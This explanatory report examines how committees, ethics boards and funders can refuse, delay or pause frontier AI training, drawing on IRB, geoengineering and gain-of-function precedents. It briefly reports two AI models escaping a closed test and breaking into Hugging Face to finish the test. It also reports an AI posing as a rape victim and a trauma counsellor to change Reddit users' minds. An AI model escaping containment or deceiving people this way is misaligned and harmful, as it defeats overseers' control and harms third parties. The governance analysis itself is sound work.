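# Deciding Not to Build: How Review Bodies Stop AI Projects Before Training

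## What it means to stop an AI project before training

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to make time for better safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

People were stopping technical projects early long before AI. A hospital's ethics committee can turn down a trial before anyone enrols a patient, a funder can decline to pay for an experiment, and a company can drop a product at the design stage. In each case a *review body*, meaning any committee, board, funder or official with a formal say, keeps the work from producing something that people have reason to fear. A *stop* is any decision with that effect, whether temporary or final. In AI, people usually fear a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. A review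 body considering an early stop must decide whether the model should exist at all, or exist yet, whereas most safety testing helps people decide what to do with a model that already exists.

### From plan to release

A frontier model is built in stages, each starting from the output of the one before. Developers rarely publish the details, but *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence made six models, with logs and intermediate versions. The team's largest model falls short of the leading companies' best, but the team followed much the same order of work.

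Developers first plan how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, and how many chips it will use and for how long. They then do small trial runs. The K2 Team, for example, settled its main choices before the full run because that run would take most of the project's computing. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how strongly each batch of data changes the model) across several model sizes, and it chose its data mix by predicting the scores a full-size model would get. Stopping a project before the full run wastes some salaries, a little computing time, and whatever the developer has promised to pay for reserved chips.

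*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest stage of training proper. The model works through a vast body of text and code and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The K2 flagship went through 15.1 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps. Pretraining produces *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, throughout the run. The team saved a copy of them about every 250 steps, so the first copy existed after about 1/1,800 of the run. A copy that early is nearly worthless, but the finished weights are valuable, and at 758 gigabytes they fit on an ordinary portable drive.

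Saved copies also make it technically easy to halt a run midway. The team's software has one command to end a run cleanly and another to resume it from the latest good copy. The flagship's pretraining went back to an earlier copy 40 times, not counting short restarts. A monitor checked every half hour for jumps in the loss, a measure of the model's errors, and could relaunch the run automatically. It tracked only the loss, so it would not have detected a dangerous skill. A *gate*, a point that a project may not pass without a recorded *go/no-go decision*, would have to be based on something other than the loss. The flagship's run had a natural place for one after 210,000 steps, when the team changed the data.

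Frontier models now also go through midtraining, as *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) notes. In the K2 Team's version, the model keeps predicting tokens, but from more carefully chosen data and much longer documents. After that comes *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model attempts tasks in a sandbox or with a search engine, a checking program scores the outcome, and training strengthens whatever worked. RL does much to turn a text predictor into an agent. In August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused RL training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller runs continued, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

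*Internal deployment*, a developer's use of a model in its own work, can begin well before any customer sees the model, and that work may include building the next one. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic requires a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future models. Release is the last stage. In the K2 Team's account, the safety check also comes near the end, after all the training, although the team measured the model's abilities throughout.

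### Four kinds of stop

The differences between kinds of interruption matter to anyone who has to record a decision or check later whether it was followed, but in public discussion people tend to call every interruption a "pause".

| Kind of stop | When it falls | What exists by then | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Before the work starts | A plan, perhaps trial results | Nothing, unless the developer returns with a new plan |
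| Delay | Before the work starts | A plan, perhaps trial results | Work starts later |
| Pause midway | During pretraining or an RL run | Partly trained weights | Work resumes from a saved copy |
| Cancellation | Any time after the start | Whatever the work has produced | Someone must decide whether to keep or delete the weights |

Whether a decision is a refusal or a delay depends on the *restart condition*, which sets out what the developer must show before work may go ahead. A delay with a condition that nobody can meet is effectively a refusal, while a refusal works like a delay if it specifies exactly what the applicant must fix. It also matters which stage of training the decision precedes. OpenAI's hold on its largest RL run was a delay because that run had not begun, but it came after an earlier stage of training, since the models it would have trained already had weights.

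Deciding not to release a model is different from deciding not to train one. A company that withholds a model still has it, so staff can use it, thieves can take it, and it can do damage during tests. The two decisions are easy to confuse because they are often made together. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its response, listed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), included pausing internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported both a decision to test more before any release and a decision to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI could have made either decision without the other. Axios' later *OpenAI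 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) grouped early access for selected partners, slower releases and paused work as measures that two companies were taking, and added that neither company was stopping. That is fair if stopping means giving up frontier development, but of the three measures, only pausing work keeps a developer from training something new.

### What an early stop prevents

If a project stops before training, there are no weights to steal. A developer cannot recover a stolen copy, and the thief has no reason to keep the safeguards on. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic gives the security of its weights as one of two main reasons for its delay.

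A model can also do harm before it is released. In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a closed test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had picked the company as a likely source of material for finishing the test. One of the two models was unreleased, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A rule about release would not have prevented the break-in, which happened during testing. Models still in development may even be riskier than released ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, points out that they may not yet have gone through safety and alignment training. Alignment training aims to make a system behave as its makers intend.

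The third attraction is that people have less invested in a project before pretraining. Most of the computing budget is unspent, and the team has a plan to defend rather than a product. Money already spent (a sunk cost) should not influence a decision about what to do next, but it tends to, as do the promises managers have made and the months engineers have put in. A committee that meets at the planning stage only has to tell colleagues to change a plan, rather than to shelve a finished model.

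Stopping a project before training does not affect models that already exist. A developer that delays its next pretraining run still has to guard the weights of its current models, which remain in use inside the company. Any danger from those models needs a separate decision.

### What makes it hard

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but do not yet know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

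The *Collingridge dilemma*, that a technology is easiest to control before its effects are known, usually unfolds over decades, but training a single model compresses it into months. Stopping at the planning stage costs little, but reviewers have only trial runs and the record of earlier models as evidence. After the RL runs, testers can test the model itself, but by then the weights exist and the money has been spent.

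Early evidence about what a model will be able to do is weak, though some results of training can be forecast. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon*, which differed nearly tenfold in size, followed almost the same loss curve once the team had put them on a common scale. But a loss curve is a poor guide to which particular skills a model will have. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* found that even after pretraining, simple measurements did not reliably predict how well models would do after further training, so the team compared them by giving each a short, fixed amount of that training and testing the result. The differences at stake were small, a few points on programming tests, and a leap in hacking ability might be easier to predict. Even so, a reviewer who must judge before pretraining has less evidence than that team had.

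The idle staff, lost sales and delayed benefits that follow an early stop are visible at once, but the harm it averts stays hypothetical. Nothing happens whether the stop was wise or needless, so the reviewer cannot easily show which it was. Decisions at this stage therefore depend heavily on the *burden of proof*, the rule that settles who must show what and what follows if nobody can. Reviewers who must prove danger will seldom be able to stop anything before pretraining, while a strictly applied requirement that developers prove safety could block every run.

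Another objection to stopping a project is that somebody else will build the system anyway. Anthropic's chief executive has made a version of this argument about the whole field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and safe AI seems possible to build. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The argument has some force against ending AI research but much less against delaying a particular training run, and Amodei announces such a delay in the same essay.

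For a single developer, the objection is about how much stopping alone can achieve. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes two ways for one developer to hold back. It can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. The first option lasts only as long as the lead, and leads are short. According to ABC News, Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer that drops out leaves the rest of the field as dangerous as before, though it can still publish safety research for others to use.

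Carlsmith, however, doubts that rivals must always race, and shows why with invented numbers for two countries. Suppose that superintelligent AI brings a 50% chance of human extinction if your side builds it first and 60% if the rival does. If the rival is rushing, rushing too looks right, because it lowers the risk by ten points and leaves your side in charge if all goes well. Now suppose that the risk falls to 10% when neither side rushes. Against a rival who is holding back, rushing adds forty points of risk, which may well outweigh the benefit of a better position afterwards. Each side then does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does. The result depends on the numbers and on both sides believing them, and Carlsmith grants that a rival who doesn't believe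 in the danger will rush regardless. Still, the model weakens the case for treating "others will build it" as a fixed fact, because whether they do may partly depend on what the first developer does.

### Who decides, and by what rule

Research ethics committees review studies for how they may affect the people involved, and funders decide what to pay for. Companies have internal committees and boards, and governments have officials whose powers are set by law. Ethics committees and funders usually don't review a commercial frontier model, because pretraining involves no volunteers to protect and the company pays for its own training. For now, the decision rests mostly with the companies, though governments could take a larger part. ABC News reports that Amodei wants legislation that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements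 in safety.

Company committees usually apply the rules of a *frontier safety policy*, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Most such policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a policy, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

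The survey found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. Meta's policy is to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, while OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a commitment to pause, but the passages that the survey quotes require a pause only if the safeguards are not ready. The article also called the August pause OpenAI's first over safety concerns.

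Nearly all of these conditions depend on what a model has been shown to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically test models during training, before deployment and after it. A policy based on these tests can interrupt a training run or hold back a release, but it gives a committee little to apply before pretraining starts. By its own account, Anthropic delayed because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was not prompted by an actual or suspected incident.

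## Choosing who decides: research ethics committees

For half a century, research ethics committees have judged projects from their plans. Americans call such a committee an *institutional review board* (IRB), and scientists may not begin the research it covers until it approves. This review comes earlier than most of the tests in frontier safety policies, but hardly any AI projects have to undergo it.

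### How a board works

In 1932 the US Public Health Service and the Tuskegee Institute began a study of how syphilis develops, and enrolled hundreds of African American men, some of them infected. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act. The Act required institutions seeking federal health money for research on people to set up a board to review that research, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's earlier report, *Protecting Human Research Subjects*, describes how officials built the review system piece by piece between 1962 and 1991, largely after disclosures of dangerous or controversial research.

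The Act also created a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles that should govern research on people. In 1991 the Department of Health and Human Services and other agencies adopted the *Common Rule*, a shared regulation that reflects these principles.

A board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. If a study carries more than minimal risk, meaning more than people face in daily life or at a routine check-up, a majority of the board must meet to review it, including a non-scientist. Many lower-risk studies can be reviewed by one experienced member. The board may approve the protocol (the study's written plan), require changes or refuse approval. It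 reviews riskier studies again at least once a year, and researchers must report any changes to the board before making them.

The criteria for approval are in section 46.111 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Researchers must keep risks down through sound design and should, where they can, use procedures that the subjects would undergo anyway. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge the research may produce. Researchers must also select subjects fairly, protect their privacy and, with some exceptions, obtain their informed consent.

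A board may approve a study only if it finds that the study meets all of these criteria, so the burden of proof is on the applicant. The applicant must show that the study's risks are low enough for what it may achieve, but doesn't have to prove that the study is safe. For reviews of AI training, this standard is a useful middle ground between requiring proof of safety and requiring proof of danger.

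### Why boards seldom see AI

The Common Rule covers research that the federal government conducts or pays for, and research at institutions that apply the rule voluntarily. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for studies of the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices. Neither normally applies to a company that trains a chatbot with its own money.

Federal funding would change little, because the rule protects only human subjects, roughly defined as living people whom researchers study by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Pretraining generally has no subjects in this sense, even though the data contain the words of millions of people. Researchers who study public posts also rarely mention ethics boards. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 survey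 in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an institutional review board or anything similar, though some of the others may have had approval without saying so.

A developer can measure a worrying skill, such as persuasion, without experimenting on the people whose words it uses. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI has tested how persuasive its models are using a downloaded copy of debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds.

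If a university did bring a training run to its board, perhaps because volunteers would help test the model, the board could consider the risks to those volunteers. But it could not reject the run on the grounds that strangers might one day use the model to break into hospitals. Under section 46.111, boards weigh risks to subjects and exclude "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The FDA's parallel rule, reproduced on FindLaw, contains the same exclusion. Boards do count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, so they weigh the good that research may do for the world against the harm it may do to participants.

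Without the exclusion, members could turn down a study of policing or drug laws because they disliked the policies its results might support. But most of the people a frontier model puts at risk are not participants in the research. Stanford University has tried to cover some of the risks this leaves out by attaching a separate ethics review to certain research grants.

### Three boards and an imaginary device

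Even for the research they do cover, boards can disagree sharply. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told Congress that between January 2008 and March 2009, federal investigators made up a medical device and asked three real boards to let them test it on people. The device was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several of the FDA's published examples of devices that carry significant risk. All three boards were independent, meaning private and outside the institutions whose research they review, and the investigators picked them for their comparatively light paperwork. The investigators sent in a vague protocol, an invented CV and a forged medical licence.

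The first board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. After receiving one, it approved the trial unanimously, and its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody on the board searched the FDA's public database, which listed no such clearance.

The second board noticed a mention of animal tests and asked for the results. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked about the study's timing and locations. The investigators lacked the expertise to invent good answers, so they withdrew both applications. When they phoned later, an employee of the second board called the protocol "junk". A member of the third said it was the riskiest thing the board had ever seen, and that the board had voted unanimously to reject it.

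Three boards, chosen partly for their light paperwork, are not enough to estimate a refusal rate for the roughly 2,300 in the country. The comparison is also imperfect, since Kutz mentions the false claim about FDA clearance only in connection with the first board. Still, chance differences in taste can't easily explain why one board voted unanimously for the device and another unanimously against it. Refusal rates can also mislead. Both of the stricter boards kept the device away from patients, but both cases ended when the applicant withdrew, so a count of final refusals might have missed them.

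Two of the three boards saw the problem, but that would have offered little protection, because a real company would have needed only one approval. The first board relied on poor information because it habitually took the applicant's word. The other two also worked entirely by e-mail, but did better because they asked to see evidence. None of the three questioned the forged licence.

In the same operation, the investigators set up a review board of their own, with invented officials, a mailbox for an address and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it plans to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the board through an online form. The department had three employees to handle about 300 registrations and about 300 applications from research institutions each month.

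ProPublica identified Coast IRB, of Colorado, as the board that approved the device. Coast admitted that it had been wrong to think its members' professional credentials protected its system well, and it later closed.

### Fees and owners

Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, and the affair strengthened a suspicion that boards that depend on fees are lenient with their clients. GAO examined this concern in its 2023 report. Independent boards made up only 2% of all boards, but their share of the drug research in FDA data had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the later figure by holding back research at universities and hospitals. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92% of the independent boards' share in 2021.

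Independent boards are faster. Two of them told the auditors that they took about three weeks from submission to approval, while two boards attached to institutions took about eighteen weeks. Part of the difference is efficiency, since independent boards can pay their members and often meet every week, whereas a university board depends largely on unpaid academics with other jobs. But several experts worried that for-profit boards would approve projects more readily and more quickly to please a client.

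There is little evidence that financial interests lead independent boards to approve bad trials. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 7% of its inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% for boards of all kinds. But the FDA does not choose which boards to inspect at random, and the most common faults in its warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures, which are much less serious than approving a dangerous trial. Universities also have financial interests, because research brings in grants. Money is a plausible cause of bad approvals, but these figures cannot show how many it has caused.

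To manage conflicts of interest, several of the independent boards that GAO interviewed exclude staff responsible for winning business from membership, and some restrict what members can learn about the company's finances. Experts told GAO that there was little evidence that such practices lead to more ethical decisions. Members also don't always follow the rules. In a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, a quarter of those who had conflicts of interest said they had voted on protocols those conflicts affected.

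Inspectors would rarely notice, because they visit few boards. The federal Office for Human Research Protections inspected an average of seven a year between 2010 and 2021, less than 1% of those it oversees. The FDA inspected 133 a year, but later found that fewer than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection were independent, even though independent boards reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates. It now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years, according to GAO.

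### Linux and Reddit

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers and phones. They wanted to test whether the people who check contributions would miss security holes. They submitted five patches (proposed changes) in all, from two false accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The dispute escalated the following April, after a separate Minnesota project irritated Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the kernel's stable releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*. He banned all contributions from the university, the department halted the research, and the researchers apologised.

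The University of Minnesota's *Research Involving Human Participants*, a policy of its governing regents, lets the university's review board approve, change or disapprove any research that the policy covers. But the researchers and the board apparently concluded that sending bad patches was not an experiment on humans. The source for this is a MetaFilter forum post, *How to get your University banned in 1 easy step* (2021), which is weaker evidence than an official record.

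If the post is right, the fault lay in the scope of the review. The conclusion is debatable, because the researchers deceived the maintainers and then watched how they reacted. But even if the board had counted the maintainers as subjects, it would have weighed their wasted time, when the larger danger was to everyone whose computer might have run the flawed code. An AI developer's plan poses the same difficulty on a larger scale.

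The Zurich committee had the opposite problem. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used an AI model to guess users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, with a prompt that falsely said the users had given informed consent. The AI changed minds three to six times as often as humans did, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

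An ethics committee had examined the plan beforehand and called the study exceptionally challenging. According to a university spokesperson cited in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments, so following the last piece of advice would have ended the study as designed. That advice amounted to a refusal, but the committee's opinions are not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead. They later told the moderators that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules.

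The main fault was therefore that the committee lacked binding power, though it may also have known too little. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that a reviewer might not have foreseen the AI posing as a trauma therapist. Hurst would still have required the researchers to get the moderators' permission and, afterwards, to explain the experiment to participants and let them withdraw their data. Either the moderators' veto or the platform's rules would have been enough to stop the experiment, without anyone having to predict what the AI would write.

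The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Retraction Watch reported that the university at first declined to block publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal. The experiment was already over when the researchers themselves dropped the paper, after a public outcry and while Reddit was preparing legal demands.

### Projects that never reach a board

Defenders of ethics boards can fairly object that counting failures and refusals is a poor way to judge the boards. A scientist who knows that a committee will read the protocol may drop the worst idea before writing it down, and committees improve many of the protocols they receive. So a board that refuses almost nothing could still prevent a good deal of harm.

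The undercover test offers some support, since questions from two boards made the applicants give up. But those applicants were impostors, and a company with a real device and a bad safety record might have answered the questions or gone to Coast instead.

Some evidence also suggests that boards get projects changed. Articles that GAO reviewed suggest that university boards are slow partly because they try to improve a study's design as well as check it for harm. But a revision does not necessarily make participants safer. Coast also asked for a revision, which made the consent form clearer even though nobody had established that the device was safe.

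GAO found no validated measure of how well boards protect people, partly because sponsors, institutions and researchers share that responsibility. Federal officials once considered a central database of adverse events (medical harms that people suffer during a study), but many commenters doubted that the figures would mean much, and the officials did not pursue it. GAO reports that the government has since gathered experts to discuss other measures but has adopted none.

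Projects that researchers never submit are even harder to count, because boards have no record of them. Someone would have to ask researchers what they had abandoned and why, or compare similar work that does and does not fall under a board's review. Some of the abandoned projects might be good studies, since fear of review can deter those as easily as bad ones. It is reasonable to believe that review deters some harmful projects, but the evidence here does not show how many, so unmeasured deterrence could not justify a training review that never stopped anything.

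### What a training review should copy

The most valuable practice to borrow is making work wait for approval, which requires the applicant to show that the plan meets written criteria. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants, adds a sensible rule that the committee will not register a study once data collection has begun. A training review could likewise refuse to approve a run that has already started, so that a developer couldn't start first and then plead sunk costs. The decision must also be binding, since Zurich's researchers were free to ignore good advice.

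Outside members are worth having too, provided they attend. US rules require a board to have a member with no tie to the institution, but allow the board to vote when that person is absent. Some university boards require an outsider at every meeting, which is the better model for a company reviewing its own training runs. The company should also exclude from the panel anyone whose job depends on launching the model.

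Training plans change constantly, and reviewers cannot reconsider every adjustment. For large research programmes, Zurich's committee uses a checklist, and a change needs a new application only if it turns a "no" into a "yes". An AI version might ask whether the run will use more computing power than planned, or whether the team has added hacking to the model's training. Zurich lets researchers judge whether an answer has changed, but for a frontier model, somebody outside the team should be able to check the training logs.

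A training review needs a broader scope than an ethics board's, because it has to consider people who have no part in the project, including those whom a stolen or misused model could hurt. It would need a defined list of such harms, or members could refuse a run because they disliked its politics. Developers should not be free to choose among competing boards, because the most lenient one would then set the standard for all. If the developer pays for the review, someone else should choose the reviewers.

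Finally, outside testers can check a training review as the investigators did, by submitting a fake proposal. Experts have proposed mock protocols as one way to assess ethics boards. For a training review, a tester could submit an invented training plan that cites a security audit nobody carried out, and see whether the reviewers ask for a copy.

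## Choosing who decides: research funders

A research funder can stop a project by declining to pay for it. The funder needs no legal power over the applicant and, unlike a board working under the Common Rule, may consider harm to anyone. Most funders use this freedom only once, when they choose among applications. By the time they learn from progress reports how the project has changed, they have already promised the money.

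*Stage-gate funding* gives a funder more chances to stop a project. The funder splits an award into instalments and makes a go/no-go decision, or gate, before paying each one. Suppose it sets aside £10 million to train a model, with £500,000 for planning, £1.5 million for trial runs and £8 million for the full run. A refusal at the last gate saves four-fifths of the money, and by then the reviewers have results from the trial runs. The arrangement works badly if the team has already signed a contract for the chips, or if the funder has announced the whole £10 million and would be embarrassed to withhold most of it.

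### SPICE and the verdict of "pass pending"

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project to find out whether particles sprayed into the stratosphere could cool the planet, as large volcanic eruptions do. For its one outdoor experiment, the team planned to float a balloon a kilometre up and pump about 150 litres of water through an attached hose, according to *Canceled*, Cressey's news report for Nature.

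The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), gave SPICE £1.6 million after a March 2010 "sandpit", a workshop where researchers devise projects together while competing for the money. *The EPSRC's Policy of Responsible Innovation* (Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) draws on interviews with people involved. One senior academic recalled that ethics came up at the start, got lost, and returned "right at the final hurdle, when they realised what they'd funded". The council then added a stage gate, a review that the balloon trial had to pass.

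The panel that met on 15 June 2011 consisted of two sociologists, an atmospheric scientist, an aerospace engineer and an environmental campaigner. They applied five criteria, which Stelzer (2020) reproduces in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*.

| What the panel asked | Its finding |
|---|---|
| Is the trial safe, with the main risks identified, managed and acceptable? | Met |
| Does it comply with the relevant regulations? | Met |
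| Will the team explain the nature and purpose of SPICE clearly to everyone concerned? | More needed |
| Has the team described future uses and effects, and arranged to review them as knowledge grows? | More needed |
| Has the team found ways to learn what the public and interested groups think of those uses? | More needed |

The panel's verdict was "pass pending". One member told Murphy and colleagues that the panel had apparently agreed that failing one criterion meant failing altogether, which created some pressure to choose "pass pending" instead. The panel member took the verdict to mean that the trial would pass if the team produced adequate answers, but the team seemed to think it had already passed and only had some paperwork left. Its leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, blogged the next day that SPICE had passed the gate "pending some further effort", and in September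 a press release announced that the test would take place within months.

Campaign groups were already protesting when the EPSRC postponed the trial, and more than 50 organisations signed a petition to cancel it. The panel had planned to meet again to judge the team's revised answers but never did. It would have helped to write down in June what "pending" required, who would judge the answers, and that nobody should announce a launch date in the meantime.

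Watson called off the trial in May 2012 and gave two main reasons. The first was that going ahead seemed premature before anyone had agreed on rules for such experiments, even though Watson found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment". The second was a patent application for a similar balloon system. The applicants included Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the SPICE team, and Peter Davidson, a consultant who had been a mentor at the sandpit. They had filed it before the team proposed SPICE, but Watson said the team learned the details only a year into the project.

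Davidson insisted that the council had known about the possible patent, and The Conversation also reported that the funders heard of the potential conflict before they awarded the grant. Another sandpit mentor had not known of the patent application and was unhappy to learn of it. Nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing, and Hunt said that any income would go to climate charities. But Physics World reported that some of the team feared the patent would let opponents say people stood to profit. None of the panel's five criteria covered ownership of the technology. A funder could easily add ownership to its criteria, and it would be one of the first things to check for a commercial AI model.

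The gate only delayed SPICE, and the project's leader then ended it. Hunt told Physics World that the team had had enough of waiting. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

Stelzer concludes instead that public participation can set research back, and would rely more on expert assessment. The petition did follow the extra consultation the panel had asked for, but Watson's stated reasons were the missing rules and the patent, and expert reviewers could have raised both. The panel also had trouble with its scope. One member had expected to review a geoengineering technology and was uncomfortable to find that the panel was reviewing whether a balloon would stay up. Reviewers of a small training run would face the same confusion unless the funder told them whether to judge only the run or also the larger model it was meant to lead to.

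### SCoPEx and the owner of the launch site

Harvard researchers planned to go further than SPICE with the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). A steerable balloon would release about 100 grams of calcium carbonate at a height of 20 kilometres, then fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread. The team first wanted to test the equipment without releasing anything, in a June 2021 flight from a range near Kiruna in northern Sweden.

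Harvard had set up an advisory committee to examine the project's ethical and social side. The committee could only advise, but the Swedish Space Corporation runs the range at Kiruna, and its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* called the committee's approval a "basic prerequisite" for the flight. This requirement gave the committee a power that the Zurich ethics committee lacked, because the researchers could not launch from Kiruna without its approval, even if they disagreed with its advice.

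On 31 March 2021 the company called off the flight under pressure from the indigenous Saami people and environmental groups, according to Goering (2021). The company said that scientists were divided over geoengineering. The committee also wanted a postponement and recommended public engagement in Sweden before any SCoPEx research there, AFP reported in *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled* (2021). The committee expected this to delay the flight until 2022 and planned a "listening-based engagement activity", as The Harvard Crimson quoted it. The team accepted the advice. No flight followed, and the website of the Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, dates the project's cancellation to March 2024.

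The equipment test posed little physical danger, and the objections were mostly to what it might lead to. Consultation is an awkward condition for restarting a project, because the team could finish every meeting and still not know whether it could proceed. It suits decisions that depend on consent, but for decisions about risk, reviewers should also say what result would satisfy them.

### Gain-of-function research

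The American government has used its funding to stop research that is much more dangerous in itself. In biology, an organism gains a function when a genetic change gives it a new or stronger ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* traces the wider use of the term "gain of function" to 2011 and two controversial projects on H5N1 bird flu, both funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). People feared that a laboratory might create a pandemic virus and then let it escape.

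In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments of this kind. Two flu projects had already passed scientific review and received grants. NIH redirected the money to safer research within the same awards rather than taking it back, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

The pause ended for the health department in December 2017, when it adopted a review framework called P3CO. No other agency developed a framework, but none had reported funding such research, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Under P3CO, a project needed scientific merit before a review group in the department weighed its risks and benefits. For the two paused projects, the group also asked whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.

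The group reviewed four projects. It accepted the two flu projects with changes, and they received funding in 2019, more than four years after the pause began. In the other two, referred in 2019 and 2024, it found the work on enhanced pathogens unacceptable. The funder paid for the rest of the 2019 project but for none of the 2024 one. Funders can often remove a dangerous part without ending a whole project. Reviewers might similarly let an AI developer train a model on condition that it leaves out an RL run on hacking, provided they have reason to think the model won't learn to hack anyway.

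Two of the four projects were refused, which is a high rate, but four is very few for more than six years. Either such research is rare, or many projects that should have gone to the group never did. The Congressional Research Service describes one disputed case, a study of bat coronaviruses by the EcoHealth Alliance in which American scientists worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics argue that it should have come under both the pause and the framework. Outsiders can't tell how good the screening was without knowing which projects officials looked at and decided not to refer. In 2026, GAO found that the health department still didn't always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

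The rules have changed repeatedly since. In May 2024 the White House announced that more studies would need special review, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Universities had prepared for the new rules to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. That same month President Trump ordered a new policy and a suspension of funding until it was in place. Agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* reported in September 2026 that they would stay suspended. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

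The replacement, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. To count as dangerous, research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent spread more easily, weakening the effect of a vaccine, or recreating an extinct pathogen, and it must also be capable of seriously harming society. If a proposal might meet this definition, a new independent body advises the funding agency, usually within 90 days.

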